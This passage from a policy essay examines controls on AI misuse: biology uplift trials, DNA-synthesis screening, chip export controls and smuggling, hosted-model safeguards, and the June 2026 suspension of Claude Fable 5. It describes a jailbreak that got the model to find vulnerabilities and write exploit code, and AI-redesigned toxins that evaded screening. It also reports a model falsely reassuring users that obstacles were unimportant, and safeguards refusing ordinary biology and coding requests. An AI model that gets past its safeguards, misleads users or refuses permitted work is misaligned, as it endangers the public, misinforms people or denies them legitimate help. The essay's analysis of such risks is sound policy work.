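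Amazon counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test. Biology showed the least uplift of the four fields. Experts judged that 19% of the AI-assisted biological plans contained expert-level instruction, but estimated that such a plan had, on average, a 7% chance of leading to a successful release. Requiring uplift in both comparisons is strict, and some smaller effects did not count. In chemistry, for example, the model helped people improve the practical side of plans they had already written.

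Amazon added safeguards and says the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. These safeguards help only while the company keeps the model on its own servers. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the 7% is an expert's guess. The two studies also measured different things, since a novice can answer many more biology questions correctly and still be unable to combine the answers into a workable plan.

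Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a newer trial, which tested whether the American company's Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. This comparison is a sensible way to judge a release because it measures only what the new model adds to what people can already get. But Reflection acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance, covered a single pathogen and involved no laboratory work.

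### Does AI help in the laboratory?

The best evidence on practical skill comes from a laboratory trial of 153 novices, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants, mostly undergraduates, were recruited around Boston. From June to August 2025, they had 39 four-hour sessions to learn five tasks, from basic pipetting to producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. Together these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught the participants any technique or told them which materials to use. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

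Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and skilled forecasters had expected 27% and 12%. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also finished that task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without.

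After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range rules out a very large effect but is consistent with either a substantial benefit or a small disadvantage. Because so few people finished the core tasks, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of their odds of success. It is therefore better evidence that the work is hard than that AI does not help.

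The participants' experience fits the tacit-knowledge account. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Over the weeks, people with AI became less confident that it was useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The models gave good instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. One result does not fit this account. Researchers had expected growing cells to depend heavily on mentoring, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet.

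The trial was easier than real life because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to find materials without attracting attention, and never combined the tasks into one project. But it was also harder, because they had to work alone, could not study at home and had only eight weeks, restrictions that a patient group would not face. The models tested are also well over a year old, and those available in late 2026 are much stronger.

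Whether the skill barrier still holds is now in dispute. According to a later analysis described in the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the trial understates the risk and people exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge. The analysis found that current frontier models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, the experiment Vogel had used to show how much craft such work requires. In 2025, the models still made errors that a novice could not spot. But a novice may be unable to follow even accurate instructions, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of comparable size with 2026 models. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that AI has made information much easier to find and understand, and has made the laboratory work easier by an unknown amount.

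### What developers conclude about their models

Developers have to decide on safeguards without waiting for that trial. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating some of its models as highly capable in biology as a precaution. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic harm. It passes the higher one if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

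In its September 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it is hard to be sure whether the model passes the lower threshold, but treats it as if it does. The company concludes that the model does not pass the higher threshold. Biologists who tested a version without safeguards gave it a median score of two out of four, indicating that it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it zero.

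According to the card, testers found that some of the model's figures were guesses and some quantities were wrong by a factor of ten or more. The model also reassured users that practical obstacles were unimportant until somebody challenged it. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught these errors, while others kept them in their work. Aum's biologists, who did not recognise a harmless strain, would have missed them. This unreliability protects against novices for now, but developers are working to remove it because it also frustrates legitimate scientists.

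Anthropic was less confident about the previous model, Mythos 5. Its June 2026 card calls the decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment" than before and says that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These are Anthropic's assessments of its own products. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the September conclusion, wants Anthropic to run more tests with people, develop new tests with outside organisations and commission independent risk assessments.

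The safeguards can block too many harmless requests from ordinary users. For this reason, Anthropic cut blocked biology requests on its public model by about 85% in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It kept the blocks on sensitive virology and toxicology. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two newest models are the same system, with biology safeguards on the version open to everyone. Biomedical organisations can apply to use the other version.

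### DNA-synthesis screening

An attacker whose AI model knows everything relevant and answers every request still needs physical material. Many modern ways to make a dangerous virus involve synthetic DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to buy it. Screening gives governments a way to control materials that works the same whether the attacker got advice from a hosted model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

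The main weakness of screening is that it doesn't cover every supplier. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to screen both orders and customers. The group has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity, but an attacker needs only one supplier among the rest, which is the old problem of foreign availability. Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the fragments. Small machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory could eventually let some customers avoid suppliers' checks.

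At the start of 2026, American companies that sell synthetic DNA had no general legal duty to screen orders. Under a 2024 federal framework, researchers with government funding were supposed to buy from companies that did. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but the deadline passed without a new version. A bipartisan Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would make screening compulsory. Britain had voluntary guidance, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed legal duties for sellers as part of its Biotech Act.

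Compulsory screening would be cheap compared with most of the controls in this history, since the companies already know what each customer has ordered and where to send it. It also appeals to some people who oppose restrictions on AI. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for making society more resilient to biological and cyber risks instead of letting governments restrict what AI companies release. They add that governments have been reluctant to pay for resilience.

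AI may weaken DNA screening too. A team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The team worked with the software's makers on an update before publishing, and the updated software caught most of the redesigned sequences. Anthropic now tests whether its models can design DNA that gets past screening. Suppliers can keep updating their software as such methods improve. But screening would not have stopped Aum, because neither its sarin nor its anthrax required synthetic DNA.

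## AI chips and rented computing power

Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that train and run large models. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, manufactures the best of them, using lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can supply. A server full of these chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and needs a building with heavy power and cooling, so officials can follow servers through customs records and spot the largest sites in satellite images. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025. Chips are also scarce, which gives the countries that control the supply more leverage. CNAS (2026) calls chip production a binding constraint on how fast anyone can add computing power.

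Unlike uranium, an AI chip can be rented over the internet by someone on another continent, who never has to import anything. Controls therefore have to cover the use of chips as well as their shipment, and American rules took four years to cover both.

### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just under the limits, and a year later the department tightened the limits to cover those too. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* lists the rule's exceptions, including one for 18 allies and partners and another for small amounts of compute going almost anywhere. The Trump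 administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

It then loosened the policy on China itself. In December 2025 it agreed to allow sales of the H200, an Nvidia chip one generation behind the newest. Under the formal rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, officials review licence applications case by case instead of presuming they will refuse them. Exporters have to certify that the sale won't delay American orders and that shipments to China won't exceed half of what they ship to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips.

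*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites estimates that the policy could let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. In *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, Crawford (2026) relays a Reuters report that another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to rely on Chinese chips, had not approved large-scale imports. China's own government was therefore restricting H200 imports more tightly than the export policy was.

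On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule restricting the rental of AI chips. Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent chips abroad that it was not allowed to buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already have such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the short-lived control on model weights.

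### How many chips got through

Researchers can't count smuggled chips directly, so they estimate the number from incomplete evidence. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents (the processing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips) by the end of 2025. That is a quarter of the compute China is thought to have imported legally or made itself.

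Trade records also suggest smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. Its report *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China, which is roughly a million H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts each, including the server and its cooling. Some of the firm's evidence is weaker than it sounds. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does, but China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. The category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may export.

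Chips travel by routes similar to those that machine tools take to Russia. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS report, traces them through university purchases and Southeast Asian middlemen. The best-known importer, Megaspeed, is nominally Singaporean and bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Commerce Department added the company to its trade blacklist in November 2026.

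Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is right, the controls in force before November 2026 failed to block this compute, though Chinese companies may have paid more for it or waited longer.

### The gap that remains

China is still far behind in compute. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images and calculated how much heat the units could remove to estimate how much power the servers could draw. From this and Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

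National estimates also show a wide gap, and unlike comparisons of single sites, they would not mislead if China spread its chips over more sites. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times China's compute. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which counts compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, puts the ratio at about six to one before any tightening of controls. It projects that strict enforcement would double the ratio to twelve to one in 2027. The projections for 2030 depend heavily on how quickly Chinese factories expand. Under strict controls, the ratio is seventeen to one if they expand slowly and five to one if they expand quickly. Under a looser policy, it is five to one with slow expansion and three to one with fast expansion.

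The factories are short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that supplies AI processors with data. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia will also get more computation from each gigabyte. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

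### Is compute what holds China back?

Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese laboratories, particularly start-ups, are short of compute because of export controls and because they have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei can't meet demand at home and has shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world. This suggests that foreign availability, which undermined CoCom, is still a minor problem for chip controls.

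The other reading is that Chinese companies have worked around the shortage with more efficient models and their own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI laboratories, has adapted models to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. The evidence on training is weaker. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights) on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China asks in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* whether that is technically plausible. A Huawei executive claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the controls, but this claim deserves little weight because Huawei sells the chips.

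The arithmetic from the first section helps reconcile the two readings. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a laboratory with a ninth of its rival's compute reaches the same level ln(9)/ln(10) years later, or about 11 months. If it falls threefold a year, the lag is two years. Brookings puts the actual lag at several months or more, which fits the faster rate better. A laboratory can also concentrate its chips on one training run and copy methods that others have discovered. The shortage will have more effect on how many experiments it can run and how many customers it can serve.

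A small actor can download a strong model once any laboratory has trained and published one. Chip controls on China can delay that, but they have no effect on the model file after its release. They may not have delayed the most prominent example, Moonshot AI's Kimi models, very much. Chinese financing filings indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers in China from a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

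### What it costs to run Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an open-weight model whose release, as Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, observes, squeezed a year of unsettled policy arguments into a single news cycle. It has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they fill

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes.

The whole model should fit in the chips' fast memory to run at a useful speed. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so ten can hold the weights with 10 gigabytes to spare. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, and longer conversations need more. Suppliers usually put eight H200s in a server, so the practical choice is two servers. Their sixteen chips have 2.26 terabytes, which leaves about 860 gigabytes for working memory.

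Cloud companies typically charge a few dollars an hour for an H200, less on a long contract and more when supply is tight. The table gives the cost of renting sixteen at three rates.

| Rent per chip-hour | One hour | 40 hours | 30 days without a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $32 | $1,280 | $23,040 |
| $4 | $64 | $2,560 | $46,080 |
| $8 | $128 | $5,120 | $92,160 |

At the middle rate, the actor with $100,000 from the first section could run one of the largest open-weight models day and night for about two months. A week's use would cost less than a used car. Buying the chips would be much more expensive. Megaspeed paid an average of about $34,000 a chip, and at that price sixteen would cost roughly $540,000. But few small actors have a reason to buy, and smaller models need much less hardware. Some run on home computers.

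Chip controls could in principle raise these rents by making chips scarcer, or lower them by leaving more chips for everyone outside China. Either way, the effect on a small renter is modest, since doubling the rent from $4 to $8 adds about $2,600 to a 40-hour job. Better chips also keep lowering the price, through what Pilz and colleagues call the access effect.

Two rented servers can run one installation of the model, which can handle a few dozen conversations at once, though each runs slower than it would alone. That is enough to look for a way into one company's network or to help one person plan something. Searching the software of thousands of companies at once, or trying thousands of approaches to a hard problem, takes many more chips. A thousand installations need 16,000 chips, which rent for $64,000 an hour or $46 million a month, and few providers could supply that many at short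 notice. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so by that measure Horinger could run about 5,000 installations and Colossus 2 about 70,000.

Small actors therefore still have less compute than large ones, but this limits only the amount of work they can do. The difference could matter a great deal for defenders, since a large company can check all of its code while a gang has enough compute to examine only part of it, although the gang may need to find only one flaw.

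### Rules that could reach a small renter

The controls in force in late 2026 mostly do not affect someone who rents sixteen chips. The November rule applies to data centres that provide companies from embargoed countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. The January rule puts the H200 below 21,000 units, so the threshold is more than 570 H200s, or over 35 times the sixteen that Kimi K3 needs. A small firm in São Paulo can now buy a server only if its supplier gets a licence, but it can still rent one in Virginia.

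Reporting rules have usually targeted training. A Biden executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations to the government, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sixteen H200s running at full speed would take about 200 years to reach that figure. A threshold low enough to cover a cluster that small would also cover many university departments and start-ups, and officials would receive far more reports than they could read.

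Several proposals would have chips confirm their location. In the usual design, a trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply received within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,000 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, one of several chip bills before Congress in 2026, would require some form of location checking on exported chips. This could make smuggling considerably harder. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips would have been easier to find, or their absence harder to explain. But location checks would not detect a criminal who rents chips, because those chips are in the data centre where they belong. The checks would also give the manufacturer, and perhaps the American government, a continuing record of where customers keep their hardware.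 Some foreign buyers would see that as a reason to choose another supplier once they could.

Customer checks are the controls that come closest to reaching small renters. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models, but the Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. Existing checks are narrower. The January rule on H200s requires Chinese buyers to screen their remote users, and the November rule gives data centres a reason to ask where their large customers are headquartered. Neither requires a cloud company to identify someone renting two servers in Ohio or Lagos. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues for a know-your-customer scheme, mainly so that Washington can see how China uses American chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which Nanos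 and colleagues listed among pending bills in December 2026, would put remote use of chips more firmly under export-control law.

Checking identities would be fairly cheap for large providers, which already know who pays them. The greater harm would be to privacy. A provider cannot tell from a name and a bank card what a customer is running. To find out, it would have to inspect the work itself, including the confidential data of hospitals, law firms and competitors. Such rules can also hurt trade. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that companies had delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business within about two weeks of the November rule, although that rule covers only large customers from a few countries. Checks on every renter would affect many more businesses, and small cloud companies would find them hardest to afford.

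Such checks would probably stop careless people and help police trace others after a crime, but they might delay someone with a stolen identity or a front company by only a few days. The supply is also too large to watch closely. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that of about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025, some 9 million are available for anyone to rent. A person running Kimi K3 needs about 16 of them, and can look for a provider in any country that doesn't require the checks.

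## Hosted frontier models: restricted access and the June 2026 export order

The developer of a hosted model can see what its customers do with it, because every request and answer passes through servers it controls. A cloud company that rents out chips usually can't tell what its customers run on them. The developer therefore has far more control over how people use its product than any exporter of machine tools or drones had. In June 2026 the American government tried to take over part of that control, and for almost three weeks nobody could use the most powerful model then on general sale.

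### What a host can do

When Anthropic launched that model, Claude Fable 5, it combined most of the methods available to a host. It had trained the model to decline dangerous requests, and it ran classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of misuse. Anthropic said at the launch that if the classifiers link a request to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company also began keeping records of all traffic for 30 days, because some attacks only become visible across many requests.

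DJI's no-fly software ran on the customer's own drone, where a skilled owner could tamper with it. A host's classifiers run where customers can't reach them, and the host can replace them for everyone at once. But users can still try to jailbreak the model, which means prompting it in a way that gets around its safeguards. A minor jailbreak might produce a single answer that the classifiers should have blocked, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful help. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak gets answers only to those.

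Before the launch, outsiders who were offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak spent more than 1,000 hours looking and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects somebody will eventually find one, and aims to make the work slow and expensive enough for its monitoring to catch attempts before they succeed.

### Staged release to vetted users

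A host can also withhold a model from nearly everyone. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, through its Project Glasswing programme. The programmer Willison (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare.

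AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) states that only organisations on an allow-list could use the model on Amazon's cloud, with priority for companies critical to the internet and maintainers of widely used open-source software. Anthropic later added about 150 organisations. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access by early June.

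OpenAI let more people apply for access through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. Individuals can verify their identity on a web page and companies can apply through a sales representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved users get fewer refusals when they do security work. The company kept its most permissive models for smaller groups. It offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In May it launched GPT-5.5-Cyber for organisations that protect critical infrastructure, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5-Cyber for vetted defenders*.

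Anthropic's invitation list gives criminals almost no way in, but it also excludes small security firms unknown to the company. OpenAI's scheme can reach those firms, but proof of identity reveals little about what someone intends to do.

The public waited 63 days, from 7 April to 9 June, for a Mythos-class model, and defenders used the time to find and fix flaws. Small actors outside the programme still lack access to the full hacking ability, at least from Anthropic. In the company's own tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade them. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that a later version without those blocks, Mythos 5.1, also went only to vetted organisations.

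### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted and went only to Glasswing partners. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most advanced models to the government before release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to Anthropic told Reuters officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release.

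Then researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Officials learned of this and spent hours on the phone with the company. What happened in those calls is disputed. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that a White House official told Politico the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort". David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw in the safeguards or withdraw the model.

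At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter immediately required the company to have a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model in any country. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

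| Period in 2026 | Customers with access to Fable 5 | Customers with access to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9–12 June | Anyone | Glasswing partners |
| 12–26 June | None | None |
| 26–30 June | None | Approved American organisations |
| From 1 July | Anyone | Approved American organisations, with others to follow |

Lutnick said the reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable.

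Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process.

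Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If these results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers no new capability. But Anthropic had a strong interest in playing down the report, and an official could reasonably respond that a small gap in the safeguards may be a sign of larger ones.

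Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports two explanations for the order. Some people suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already feuding with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Others thought the company had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. The feud may have made the order harsher, but it can't be the whole explanation, since OpenAI soon faced restrictions too.

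### Partial clearance and return

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 remained unavailable. More than 100 companies and institutions, all American, were to get access to Mythos 5, according to Fatimah's *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the original ban had also cut off cyber defenders in partner countries.

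The same day, OpenAI said that at the government's request it would first release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners approved by officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal" (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The wider release followed in July.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with officials on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

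The main technical change was a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes user complaints that the model now refused basic biology questions and more programming tasks.

Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, and began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is close to a test of foreign availability. If both sides had already agreed on such a scale, they could at least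 have argued about a measurement in June.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a user abroad receives only its answers, whereas a foreign chip buyer receives the chip itself. The Commerce Department had long treated this kind of remote use as a service. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the department power over remote use, which suggests that it does not already have that power.

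Whether the export rules cover a hosted model depends partly on what the government is trying to control, as the law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The model's weights fit the rules best. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. The model's answers might fit too, because the rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some answers could help with a cyberattack. It is much less clear that the rules cover access to the running model, which is what the June order restricted.

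The department relied on the "deemed export" rule to reach foreigners inside the United States. The rule treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a prompt releases anything, since the user never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that distillation lets users rebuild much of a model from its answers. The essay responds that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, yet the rules don't treat sharing object code as a deemed export.

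Controlling a model's answers has a stronger legal basis but may be unworkable. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that some answers already count as exports, and that the company running the model is probably the exporter. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four American developers with plain questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category, although nobody tested the information by building anything from it. Whether an answer needs a licence depends on who receives it and where, and users can lie about both. A popular model also writes millions of answers a day, and an expert may need hours to classify a single document.

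The order also went beyond its stated purpose. One of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including China and Russia, but the licence requirement also covered Canadians and Britons. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned so, as with encryption, the government changed course before a court could rule.

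### What the shutdown cost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. Al Carns, a former British defence minister, complained that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised business customers to find every internal tool that might pass requests to the two models, and every foreign employee who could use such a tool.

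Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote that the order had taken the best models away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Several European politicians called American control over access a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own systems. Their remarks may have little effect, since politicians often call for technological independence but seldom fund it.

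Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, write that the Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and advertised it as available across borders. They don't think the timing was a coincidence. Large models take longer than a day to train, so the order can have influenced only the release date and the advertising. But the order also gave foreign customers a reason to prefer models they can download, whose use no host can monitor.

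Despite these drawbacks, the order probably made Anthropic fix the jailbreak sooner. But it is hard to identify an attacker it delayed, because anyone who wanted to repeat what the Amazon researchers had done could have used Opus 4.8 on the evening of the shutdown.

### Distillation

Even a host that vets its customers carefully has to send them answers, and a rival can use those answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Because distillation doesn't copy the weights, the rival still needs a capable model to start from and enough compute to train it, which rules out most small actors. Those actors benefit later if the rival publishes the resulting model. Fable 5 has classifiers to detect distillation because Anthropic fears that others will use it to release abilities close to the frontier without safeguards.

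On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models to build competing ones. In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

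People close to the matter disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters reported in November (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*) that, according to one American official, Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both sides have an interest in their answer, because the American view implies that better enforcement would restore the lead, while the Chinese view gives more credit to Chinese engineers. The best evidence would come from training the same model with and without outputs from American models, and only the Chinese companies could make that comparison.

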